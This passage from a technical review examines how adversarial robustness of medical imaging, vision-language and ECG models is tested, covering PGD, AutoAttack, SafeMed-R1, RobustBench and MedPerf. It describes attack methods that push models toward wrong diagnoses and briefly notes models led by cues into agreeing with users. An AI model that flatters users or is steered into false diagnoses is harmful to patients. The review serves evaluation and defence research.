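Malik and colleagues report scaling images to the range from 0 to 1 but give no CT window. Daza and colleagues clipped the most extreme values, then subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. If they applied a limit of 8/255 to the result and the standard deviation was 100 Hounsfield units, their limit was about 3 Hounsfield units. The limits in the two papers could therefore differ fourfold even if Malik and colleagues used the narrow window, and fortyfold if they used none, although both are reported as 8/255. The CLIPSeg results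 have the same ambiguity. Such models usually divide pixel values by about 0.27, so if Budathoki and Dhakal applied the limit after that step, their ε of 0.5 was equivalent to about 0.13 before the division.

Dietrich and McShannon shrank ultrasound frames from 802 × 1,054 pixels to 256 × 256 and attacked the small versions. But someone tampering with hospital files would have to alter the full-size frames, and the changes would have to survive the shrinking.

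Two results at a perturbation limit of 8/255 are comparable only if both laboratories used the same window, scaling and resolution and applied the limit at the same step. Malik's and Daza's groups both released code, so another laboratory could run both groups' networks on the same CT scans, with one window and a perturbation limit stated in Hounsfield units.

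## Vision-language models, language models and heart tracings

A vision-language model takes text along with an image, as text-prompted segmentation models do, but it answers in words. A doctor might give it a CT slice and ask which organ looks abnormal. These models are harder to test than classifiers because they can answer the same question differently each time and an attacker can alter the question as well as the image.

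Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMed-R1*, report that the accuracy of medical vision-language models with ordinary training falls from 95% to about 25% under PGD attacks, while a model trained with their method keeps 84.45%.

### How SafeMed-R1 trains a model

They began with Qwen3-VL-4B, a public model with about four billion parameters that comes in two versions. One answers directly and the other writes out its reasoning first. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct worked answers. The reasoning version then went through a second stage, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, a separate reward model scores the reasoning in each, and GRPO compares each score with the group's average:

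$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r) + \epsilon_{std}}}$$

Here r_i is the score of answer i, r̄ is the average score, and ε_std is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get values of about −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16, so training makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely.

Both stages use PGD. In the first, it searches for image changes that raise the model's error on the correct answer, and in the second, for changes that lower the expected reward. The reward model scores the reasoning whether or not the final answer is right, so the second search finds images that make the reasoning worse without necessarily making the diagnosis wrong.

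The test questions come from OmniMedVQA, a collection built from 73 public medical datasets. Pramana and colleagues selected 88,995 image-question pairs covering eight kinds of imaging, trained on 71,333 and tested on 17,662. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no medical training | 78.00 | 59.50 |
| MedGemma-4B, a public medical model | 68.75 | 54.38 |
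| Ordinary fine-tuning, direct answer | 95.43 | 26.07 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, reasoning first | 94.25 | 25.14 |
| SafeMed-R1, direct answer | 92.77 | 82.27 |
| SafeMed-R1, reasoning first | 91.47 | 84.45 |

Each figure is the unweighted average over the eight kinds of imaging, so 848 questions about retinal scans count as much as 6,370 about MRI. Pramana and colleagues do not say whether one patient's images could be in both the training and test sets. Such overlap would raise all the fine-tuned scores.

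They conclude that written reasoning makes a model more robust, but only one of their two comparisons under attack supports this. In the other, which used ordinary fine-tuning, the reasoning model did slightly worse. In the supporting comparison, the reasoning model led by 2.2 points, but it had also gone through a second stage of adversarial training, which could explain the lead.

### An attack that stops near chance

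An accuracy of 25% is oddly high for undefended models under a white-box attack. The questions are multiple choice, and guessing among four options scores 25%. An effective attack pushes accuracy below that by steering the model towards a wrong option. PGD at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of Dong and colleagues' undefended eye network to 0.0%. The fine-tuned models in *SafeMed-R1* still scored between 17% and 35% on every kind of imaging, so the attack may have obscured the evidence in the images without finding the most damaging change. A stronger attack might also lower the 84.45%.

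The models without this fine-tuning lost even less. Qwen3-VL-4B kept three-quarters of its accuracy without any defence. The 80 published scores for the five such models that Pramana and colleagues attacked are all whole percentages, whereas the fine-tuned models' scores have two decimal places. Either the 80 scores are rounded, or each model answered only 100 questions per kind of imaging, which would give each score a margin of error of up to 10 points.

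The fine-tuned models' scores on retinal scans fail the whole-number check that also revealed oddities in the survey by Dong and colleagues. Each of the 848 retinal scan questions accounts for 0.118 percentage points of accuracy, but none of the six published accuracies, such as 99.32% and 88.83%, matches a whole number of correct answers. Averaging over several runs or using a different test set would explain this.

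### What a checker would need

Rerunning the attack requires its budget, step count and loss. Pramana and colleagues give these settings only for the training attack, which has a budget of 0.01, takes five steps of 0.002 and changes the input embeddings, the numbers into which the model converts its input. The test attack changes the image itself. On pixels that run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 would be about 2.6 brightness levels, but embeddings have no fixed range, so nobody can convert one budget into the other. If the test attack also used five steps, it was probably weak, since Mądry and colleagues measured lower accuracy with 20 steps than with seven.

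The choice of loss matters more here than for a classifier. If the test reused the second-stage loss, it attacked the quality of the reasoning and may have left many answers unchanged. That loss also depends on text that the model samples word by word, so the attacker has to estimate the gradient from several sampled answers. With too few samples, the estimate is mostly noise, and the model looks robust for the same reason as the randomized defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

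Random outputs also affect the scoring. The published settings list both random sampling, at a temperature of 0.7, and a beam search for evaluation, which looks for the most likely answer and normally gives the same one every time. If a model answers an altered image correctly 80% of the time, its score on many such images depends on the rule for combining repeated answers.

| Scoring rule | Robust accuracy |
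|---|---|
| One answer per image | 80% |
| Majority of five answers | 94% |
| All five answers must be right | 33% |

An attacker who can submit a scan five times and keep the most useful answer faces the last rule.

SafeMed-R1 also includes randomized smoothing, a step that adds random noise to many copies of the image and returns the commonest answer. It can give a guarantee, called a certificate, that no change below a certain size alters the answer:

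$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p_L)$$

R is the largest change to the input, measured as an L2 distance, that is guaranteed not to alter the model's answer. σ is the amount of noise, p_L is a cautious lower estimate of how often the most common answer appears, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If all of 100 noisy copies give the same answer, p_L is about 0.933 at 99.9% confidence, and with σ = 0.25 the guaranteed distance is about 0.375. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, this distance changes each pixel value by about a quarter of one brightness step (1/255). An attack that can change each value by up to 8/255 can move the image about 32 times as far.

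Pramana and colleagues report no certified accuracy and say the evaluation takes too much computation for large models. At 100 answers per question, the test set would need almost 1.8 million answers. They do not say whether they measured the 84.45% with smoothing on.

They also did not try an adaptive attack. They acknowledge that they tested only PGD on images, without CW, altered text or attacks aimed at the reasoning. A transfer attack would be another useful test. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) developed one for medical vision-language models and tested it on six kinds of imaging. It alters only background regions and draws the model's attention away from the diseased area. The evidence for the correct diagnosis stays in the image, which avoids the problem of the erased fracture. They say their code is available. They also introduce metrics that combine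 attack success with image quality. A later laboratory would need the two parts separately, because a faint attack that often fails and a visible one that often works can get the same combined score.

Pramana and colleagues name no repository for their code or trained models, and retraining from their description would take a lot of computing time with an uncertain result. The published schedule is 2,688 hours (112 days) on 16 graphics processors, but the reported energy use works out at about 100 watts per processor, a small fraction of what such hardware draws under load. The settings may also belong to another model. According to the appendix, the first stage trained 42.5 million parameters, or 0.57% of the total, which implies a model with about 7.5 billion parameters, nearly twice the size of the one in the results.

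Searching for the weights by name leads to the wrong model, OpenMedZoo's *SafeMed-R1*, a text-only medical language model trained to refuse risky requests. Its weights are public, but testing it would provide no evidence about the 84.45% figure.

### Medical CLIP on unfamiliar collections

In their survey, Dong and colleagues tested CLIP, a different kind of vision-language model. CLIP converts images and texts into comparable lists of numbers, so it can score an X-ray for a disease by measuring how well the image matches a phrase that names the disease. Researchers call this "zero-shot" because it needs no training examples labelled with that disease.

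They took a CLIP model trained on radiology images and fine-tuned it on the MIMIC chest X-rays with three kinds of adversarial training. They tested it with 20-step PGD on three datasets not used in training. The table gives the AUC after each kind of adversarial training.

| Test images | TeCoA | PMG-FT | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, unaltered | 0.674 | 0.692 | 0.702 |
| ChestX-ray14, attacked | 0.526 | 0.538 | 0.541 |
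| CheXpert, unaltered | 0.857 | 0.850 | 0.866 |
| CheXpert, attacked | 0.685 | 0.688 | 0.694 |
| PadChest, unaltered | 0.602 | 0.619 | 0.627 |
| PadChest, attacked | 0.483 | 0.495 | 0.505 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the robustness generalises effectively to new collections. That is fair for CheXpert, where the models still rank patients usefully under attack. But the attacked models do no better than chance on PadChest, which covers 192 diseases, and barely better than chance on ChestX-ray14.

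The table doesn't include a CLIP model without adversarial training, so it can't show how much the training helped. It may have helped a lot, because the undefended ResNet-18 that Dong and colleagues tested on ChestX-ray14 fell to 0.117 at 8/255. But they do not restate the perturbation budget for the CLIP test, and a smaller budget would also explain the better scores. The three methods differ by less than 0.03 in every row, and without repeated training runs, FARE's small lead is weak evidence that it is the best.

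These models look much worse than SafeMed-R1, but their test was harder. SafeMed-R1 was trained on the same mixture of datasets that supplied its test questions, and its score is accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A fair comparison would use the same unseen X-rays for every model, with the same attack budget applied to the same pixels.

### Altered questions and misleading cues

In much of the work on language, "adversarial" refers to misleading wording, with no search for the worst possible change. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) describes medical vision-language models with and without extra training to resist misleading cues, including those that lead a model to agree with the user. The two versions scored almost the same on standard benchmarks, but the version with extra training did better on the adversarial tests. The benefit carried over from a collection of fracture X-rays to other specialties.

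Adversarial training on pixels usually lowers clean accuracy, so this result looks better than SafeMed-R1's. But a fixed list of misleading cues is an easier test than PGD. A user can try another cue when one fails, and the published score covers only the cues on the list.

Accidental changes produce yet another ranking. *MedFM-Robust* also tested five vision-language models on questions about its disturbed images. The medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, lost less than 20% of their performance, while Google's general model Gemini-2.5-flash lost 54%. Anyone with the weights can rerun the medical models, but Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-4o-mini, which was also tested, run on their companies' servers. Once a company retires a version, outsiders can no longer rerun the test, so researchers should at least publish each model's answers to let others recheck the scoring.

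*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) applied five stress tests to models that answer medical questions. The tests remove an input such as the image, change the question's format, alter the wrong options or substitute a different image. Models with similar leaderboard scores behaved very differently, and some invented justifications or relied on the question's format. Each model gets a robustness score from 0 to 1, averaged over the five tests. This average can hide a total failure, because a model that scores 1 on four tests and 0 on the missing-image test gets 0.8, the same as one that scores 0.8 on all five.

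*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes an audit of 16 text-only language models on two public benchmarks. MedQA consists of medical exam questions and barely separates the best models because they all score so high. HealthBench contains open-ended cases developed by 262 physicians. On MedQA, the researchers first posed each question unchanged, then altered only those the model had answered correctly, which gives the corrected success rate discussed earlier.

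The test still needs a control for lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. It would get about 77.5% right on the first try, including 7.5 points by luck. If the researchers asked the same questions again, the model would miss about three-quarters of the ones it had guessed correctly, so about 7% of its correct answers would seem to fail even though the questions hadn't changed. Asking every unaltered question twice would measure this.

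The number of attempts matters too. In dynamic testing, software writes new alterations during the test. If each alteration fools a model 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, one attempt succeeds on 20% of questions and ten attempts succeed on

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

A later laboratory could therefore report a far higher failure rate for the same model just by allowing more attempts. It would also generate different alterations unless the first laboratory published its own. Access is uneven here too, because outsiders can test one of the 16 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, only while OpenAI keeps it running.

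The altered questions may also not resemble anything a clinic would see. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, warns that test datasets often differ from routine clinical data in structure and completeness. A small change to text can also change the correct answer. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds only one character, but a model is right to respond differently. Rewording a whole sentence changes many characters and may leave the meaning intact. The number of edited characters, the usual budget for text, is therefore a worse guide to meaning than a pixel budget is for images.

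### Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage over time. Han and colleagues (2020), in *Nature Medicine*, showed that an attack could change the diagnosis of a network that detects irregular rhythms in single-lead tracings. Attacks such as PGD move each point up or down without regard to its neighbours, which leaves square-edged jumps that don't occur in real heartbeats. Han and colleagues therefore built smoothing into their attack, and experts could not tell the altered tracings from real ones.

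Their attack shows why ε alone is not enough to describe a change to a tracing. A change that alternates between +0.02 and −0.02 millivolts at neighbouring points has the same maximum size as a slow rise of 0.02 millivolts, but the first looks like electrical interference and the second could be mistaken for a heartbeat. To reproduce the attack, another laboratory would need the exact smoothing as well as ε.

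Later work has mostly proposed defences. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (2024) presents a network design meant to resist such attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints* (2024) limits how fast the network's output can change. If no class score can change by more than L times the size of the perturbation, and m is the gap between the two highest scores, the diagnosis cannot change as long as

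$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{2L}$$

With L = 2 and a gap of 0.8, no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the answer. A checker can verify this kind of guarantee from the weights, without running an attack. For deep networks, though, the smallest L that anyone can prove is usually much larger than the true one, which makes the guaranteed distance proportionally smaller.

The earlier ECG networks listed in the 2024 study of Lipschitz constraints score between 97% and 99.4% on unaltered tracings from public collections. These scores are too close to distinguish the networks well, so a shared robustness test would add information. Such a test is difficult to design because tracings come in different forms. *Deep Learning Applications in 12-lead Electrocardiogram and Echocardiogram*, a 2024 review that lists adversarial attacks as a cybersecurity risk, describes ECGs stored on paper or as PDF files, with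 the 12 leads laid out in three, six or twelve rows. Some networks take the voltages as input and others take an image of the page. A voltage change of 0.02 millivolts is a fifth of a millimetre on standard ECG paper, so it may disappear when someone prints the tracing.

Scaling changes how large a change the budget allows, as it does for CT scans. Suppose the software divides every tracing by its own standard deviation, which is 0.2 millivolts for one patient and 0.5 for another. A budget of 0.2 after scaling allows changes of 0.04 millivolts in the first tracing and 0.1 in the second. A rise of 0.1 millivolts just after the main spike is one of the signs doctors use to recognise a heart attack, so in the second patient the attack could create or erase a real finding. Stating the budget in millivolts would avoid this.

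*Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* (2021) states that no earlier study had directly addressed how ordinary physiological noise affects these networks.

### Patient records and tests built for one task

This research rarely covers models that read patient records. A record mixes diagnosis codes, laboratory values, dates and free text, so no single perturbation budget suits all of it. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) illustrate how to test a patient-record model. A threat-based test makes up to a fixed number of edits to the record. A priority-based test introduces problems the model is likely to meet, such as typing mistakes or distracting medical details.

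They prefer the second kind for foundation models, which are large models that one developer trains and many users adapt to different tasks. They examined over 50 biomedical foundation models, and their percentages are all consistent with a total of 51. About 31.4% of the models (16) had no robustness test. For 33.3% (17), the evidence was consistent performance on several datasets, which they consider weak because nobody knows how the datasets are related. Only five models had been tested on data from an outside site.

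Xian and colleagues argue that a search within a fixed distance is not guaranteed to produce realistic inputs, and that testing every possible failure of such a versatile model would take too many resources. They propose that developers write a robustness specification for each task, listing the situations the model must handle. Their example for a program that drafts MRI reports includes up to 15 turns of conversation, scanners from the four largest makers, common imaging artefacts, typing mistakes, and questions about images that are not MRI scans. Their list for a pharmacy chatbot includes drug interactions, dosage limits, and requests for prescription drugs that it must refuse.

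The proposal fits clinical use better than a pixel budget because it is based on failures that a hospital can recognise. It also makes results harder to compare. Suppose one MRI program gets 88% of its reports right on scanners from four makers, and a rival gets 93% right on scanners from one. The first program might also score 93% on that maker's scans, so the two scores don't show which program is better. A developer who writes the specification can also leave out situations where the model does badly. The two example lists include no pass mark or number of test cases.

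Xian and colleagues want the research community to endorse the specifications, which would solve much of this problem within a single task. There is no need to rank systems as different as a pharmacy chatbot and an MRI program against each other, but researchers who invent a defence such as SafeMed-R1's need a common test, because they claim their method works better than others across many kinds of image.

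Neither example list includes a deliberate attack. That is reasonable for a developer who thinks attacks on hospitals are unlikely, but the omission would be serious for a program that an insurer uses to approve payments. Xian and colleagues note that the two kinds of test overlap and can be used together. The list could gain an entry with a stated attack, budget and number of steps, and developers who ran it on the same scans would get comparable figures.

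## Two shared test platforms, RobustBench and MedPerf

Two laboratories can compare their robustness figures only if they used the same images, the same perturbation budget and equally strong attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, has given researchers who work on everyday photographs a shared test since 2020. The closest equivalent in medicine is MedPerf, which tests models on hospitals' private data, though its developers designed it to measure ordinary performance rather than adversarial robustness.

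### AutoAttack's four attacks

RobustBench takes its scores from AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) built to remove the choices that make PGD unreliable. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they blame the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss in particular.

Their replacement, AutoPGD, starts with a step size of twice the budget, or 16 brightness levels for a budget of 8. It checks its progress at set points, first after 22 of its 100 steps. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

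AutoAttack runs AutoPGD twice, once with cross-entropy and once with a new loss. Suppose a network's raw scores for three labels are 9, 5 and 1, and the correct label has the 9. Cross-entropy converts the scores into probabilities, and the correct label gets 98%. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no prediction, but the probability comes so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) cancels the scale:

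$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The example gives −4/8, or −0.5, both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which steers the image towards each of nine wrong labels in turn and also needs the fourth-highest score.

The other two attacks are FAB and Square Attack. FAB, which also uses nine target labels, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Square Attack does not use the gradient. It sends the model up to 5,000 queries, trying random changes and keeping those that help the attack. An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks.

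The DLR formula does not work for many medical tasks because a network that classifies images as "fracture" or "no fracture" has no third score. Using the second score instead would make the ratio −1 for every correctly classified image, so the gradient would be zero. Anyone who runs AutoAttack on two classes has to replace or drop the DLR part, and the targeted version of DLR also fails with three classes. The attack probably loses little strength on two classes, because the cross-entropy gradient, unless it rounds to zero, points the same way as the gradient of the gap between the two scores. But Dong and colleagues and Mouton and colleagues both report AutoAttack results on two-class tasks, and another laboratory needs to know how they handled the missing score.

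### What re-testing published defences showed

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random parts, taken from recent defence papers. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had published. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The exception was a network whose developers had run PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure.

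The table gives percentages for four of the networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. A, B and C are defences from different papers.

| Network | No attack | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| B | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| C | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
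| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |

A laboratory that tested network A with cross-entropy alone would have reported 89.48% robust accuracy for a defence with no robustness. FAB found no adversarial examples for network B, while Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs, was the most effective attack. The combined robust accuracy for network B is lower than the figure for any single attack because the attacks succeed on different images.

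Croce and Hein also tested six networks with random parts, three of them at two budgets, using a version of AutoAttack that averages over repeated runs. All nine scores fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

Croce and Hein used the original trained networks where they could and retrained others from released code. Some researchers did not reply or could not supply a model or code, so the sample leaves out the defences that were hardest to check. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence but do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

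### How RobustBench accepts and ranks a model

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this one-time audit into a permanent leaderboard. To enter a defence, a team must publish a paper about it and give the organisers the trained network, though it need not release the network to the public. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. If a team sends only its own AutoAttack result, the organisers mark the entry as unverified and may remove it later.

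The images come from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The budget is 8/255 for the CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. Separate rankings cover L2 distance and common image corruptions.

The rules exclude some defences because no standard attack tests them reliably:

- Networks whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, such as those that round their inputs, mask their gradients.
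- Networks with random parts can answer the same image differently each time, so robust accuracy itself needs another definition.
- Defences that solve an optimisation problem for every image make the gradient very hard or expensive to compute.

Croce and colleagues argue that, without a mathematical guarantee, such defences often only hinder the attack. The rules would also exclude some medical defences because they have random parts, including the noise detector of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska and the smoothing step in SafeMed-R1.

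AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a permitted network, so the organisers added a warning. It appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking. Network B in the table triggered the warning, and its accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one. The leaderboard therefore has a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has measured, and the organisers invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks.

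The most useful part of RobustBench for other researchers may be its model collection, which held more than 80 networks when the paper appeared. Researchers can load any of them, with the correct preprocessing, using two lines of code. Croce and colleagues used the collection to study side effects that a single robust accuracy does not show. Most networks trained against pixel attacks were underconfident, with an average gap of 21% between confidence and accuracy, against 4% for an ordinary network. Rescaling the confidence closed much of the gap. A doctor who saw "55% melanoma" from such a network would not know that its predictions at that confidence are usually right.

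### The leaderboard in 2026 and the accuracy it costs

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 adversarially trained networks in four RobustBench rankings. The top CIFAR-10 network scored 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. The 2021 leader had scored 66.56% under attack. The newest of the 98 networks in that ranking dated from 2024.

Bunzel objects that robustness papers rarely report how accurate their networks would have been without adversarial training, so he looked up published accuracies for ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The table gives averages, in percent and percentage points.

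| Ranking | Networks | No attack | Under AutoAttack | Difference from an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | −8.52 |

The differences are approximate because Bunzel did not retrain the networks. About half of them had no published ordinary score for their exact design, so he used the score of a related design. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 13.96 points. The original developers may also have used different training schedules, which would affect the gap.

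Bunzel's other comparison, with the best ordinary model on each dataset, gives gaps of 7.7 to 29.5 points, but it is less informative about adversarial training. The best ImageNet score, 91.0%, is from CoCa, a model trained on billions of additional images. *VanillaBench* also lists 91.0% as the best score without additional data, so its filter seems to have failed.

A medical benchmark could directly measure how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by training each network with and without it on the same images, as Dong and colleagues and Mouton and colleagues did. The drop on PathMNIST was 12 points, within the range that Bunzel found for photographs.

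### One set of attacks and one kind of budget

Each RobustBench ranking for adversarial attacks tests models against one type of perturbation with one size limit. A network that resists changes of up to 8/255 per pixel may still fail if an attacker rotates the image or alters a small patch heavily. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that a good score does not guarantee safety in use.

*Auto-ART*, a preprint by independent researcher Abhijit Talluri, collects evidence on this problem. It describes an earlier benchmark that ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths against 16 networks. When the attacker could choose the worst combination, accuracy fell below random guessing. It also cites an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks, and a finding that TRADES, the training method Mouton and colleagues used, can mask gradients under some settings.

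Talluri's own software tests several kinds of budget and screens for gradient masking before running the slower attacks. He reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness on leading networks, and says that masking was present in 92% of the cases the screen flagged. The 92% does not measure how many masked networks the screen missed. He also reports that a fast screening score ranks networks much as AutoAttack does, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of at least 0.81. At 0.81, the two methods disagree on the order of about one pair of networks in ten. Nobody else appears to have checked these figures.

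RobustBench's images also limit its use in medicine. Croce and colleagues took their perturbation budgets from earlier work, where they were set so that a photograph keeps its true label. The same budget may erase a hairline fracture from an X-ray. CIFAR images also have 32 × 32 pixels, far fewer than an X-ray. RobustBench's organisers invite extensions to other fields but say that these need specialist knowledge.

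### MedPerf sends the model to the hospital

Hospitals can rarely publish their scans, so a public leaderboard cannot test models on them. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (2023) presents a platform that sends the model to the hospital's data, which its developers call federated evaluation. The engineering consortium MLCommons runs the project and stresses in *Announcing MedPerf Open Benchmarking Platform for Medical AI* (2023) that hospitals do not have to send their data to a central location.

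For the wrist X-ray model in the earlier example, the process would run as follows:

1. The organisers of a benchmark define the task and package two programs, one that prepares the X-rays and one that calculates the score.
2. The developers package their trained model so that it runs on another organisation's computers.
3. Each hospital registers a description of its dataset, without the images, and runs the preparation program on its own X-rays.
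4. The hospital downloads the model, runs it locally and calculates the score.
5. Staff review the score and approve its release, and only then does the platform receive it.

With MedPerf, every hospital uses the same preparation and scoring code, which removes one common reason why results differ. The developers learn how the model performs on patients whose data they never saw.

MedPerf's pilot studies covered segmenting brain tumours and the pancreas, and recognising stages in surgical videos. Its largest early use was the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge, in which 32 sites tested 41 models. These projects measured ordinary performance, without adversarial attacks. The launch material describes no adversarial test, although someone may have run one since.

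### A white-box attack on a hospital's own scans

MedPerf could in principle support white-box attacks, because the model is already on the hospital's computer. The model's developers would have to package it in a form that exposes its raw scores and gradients, since many programs built for clinical use return only the final answer. They would also have to accept that the hospital could inspect the model. The hospital would have to supply correct labels and let outside attack code run on patient images.

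Computing time would rise sharply. For a task with at least ten labels, if every part of AutoAttack fails on an image, the attack runs 100 steps of AutoPGD with cross-entropy, 900 with the DLR loss, 900 steps of FAB and 5,000 queries. This takes about 6,900 passes through the network, compared with one for an ordinary test. For 1,000 such X-rays, a processor that handles 500 passes a second would need about four hours. This is feasible, but large CT volumes would take far longer.

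Checking the attack would be harder than running it. An altered scan is still a patient's scan, so it cannot leave the hospital, and outside researchers could not see whether the attack had worked properly. If the preparation program rescaled the pixels before the attack applied its limit, as in the earlier wrist example, the only visible sign would be a better score. The attack program would therefore have to return evidence about itself:

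- accuracy on unaltered images, and on images with the same pixel changes scattered at random
- the largest change it made, measured on the original scale of the scan
- accuracy at several budgets, including one so large that any working attack should succeed on every image
- separate results for each attack, to reveal cases where queries beat gradients
- for each pair of models, the number of scans that only one of them read correctly, for a paired test

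All of these are totals, which reveal much less about individual patients than images do. But at a small hospital, a count of one or two patients with a rare disease could still identify someone, so staff would need to check the results before release.

Adaptive attacks are hard to develop under this arrangement. Researchers attacking a new defence usually study why each attempt failed and revise the attack, which is slow when every attempt needs a hospital's approval. They could instead develop the attack on public images and send the finished program to the hospitals. The measured accuracy would still be an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, but probably a looser one, because the attack would not have been tuned on the hospitals' own scans.

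### Shared tests of ordinary disturbances

Tests of noise and blur are easier to share because everyone can score a model on the same altered images. MedMNIST-C adds noise, blur and other disturbances to the MedMNIST test sets. *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the released version has 11 types of disturbance for blood cells and bowel tissue and 15 for skin lesions, each at five strengths. Some imitate equipment faults, such as stain deposits, air bubbles and the black corners left by a skin microscope. Mouton and colleagues took their disturbed test images from MedMNIST-C.

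Results from different sets of disturbances are not interchangeable, because the choice of datasets or disturbances could change which model does best. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tested small models on MedMNIST datasets under noise, blur, changed brightness and contrast, JPEG compression and cutout, which blanks out part of the image. The paper's own model did best overall, but another model kept a clear advantage on PathMNIST.

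An earlier medical set scores stability instead of accuracy. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, created Robust-Benchmark from the test images of three public collections of skin, eye and chest images. They applied 14 types of disturbance, including rotation, blur and "snow", at five strengths. Each original image becomes a sequence of frames with a little more disturbance, and the flip probability is the share of steps at which the network's answer changes:

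$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{1}{r(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j^{(i)}) \neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\big]$$

Here r is the number of sequences and n the number of frames in each. If a network changes its answer twice over 21 frames, its flip probability is 2/20, or 10%.

Xu and colleagues measured 9.52% for a melanoma network, 12.36% for an eye network and 38.09% for a chest X-ray network. The figures fell to 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3% after they trained the networks with their own method, MPAdvT, which Dong and colleagues later included in their benchmark.

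These near-zero values are weak evidence of robustness, because the formula never uses the correct label. A network that always gives the same answer has a flip probability of zero. Xu and colleagues' accuracies for five standard melanoma networks on unaltered images all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 379, the size of the 2016 ISIC challenge test set. Of those images, 304 are benign, so always answering "benign" scores 80.2%. Xu and colleagues report the same accuracy for their melanoma network under attack after ordinary adversarial training. MPAdvT raised it only to 82.4%.

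The same weakness affects Xu and colleagues' conclusion that larger networks are less stable. VGG19, the most stable of the networks they compared on melanoma, classified 316 of the 379 images correctly, only 12 more than it would have by labelling every image benign. Its predictions may have rarely changed because it seldom predicted melanoma. Xu and colleagues released their code and trained models, so a reader can check this by counting the melanomas each network detected.

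The chest figure of 38.09% is not comparable with the other two. The table gives it for the whole dataset, but the text gives it for changes of scale alone. The chest network also has 14 outputs, and the formula appears to count a flip when any of them changes. If each output flipped independently on 3.4% of steps, at least one would flip on about 38% of steps.

### Average failure or worst failure

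Some researchers want to score robustness to small changes by the average case as well. They call the result probabilistic robustness, the probability that a network still gives the correct label y when a random change δ alters the image x:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x, \gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) = y\}\big], \quad \|\delta\| \le \gamma$$

The limit γ plays the same role as ε. To estimate the probability, a tester draws many random changes and counts the correct answers.

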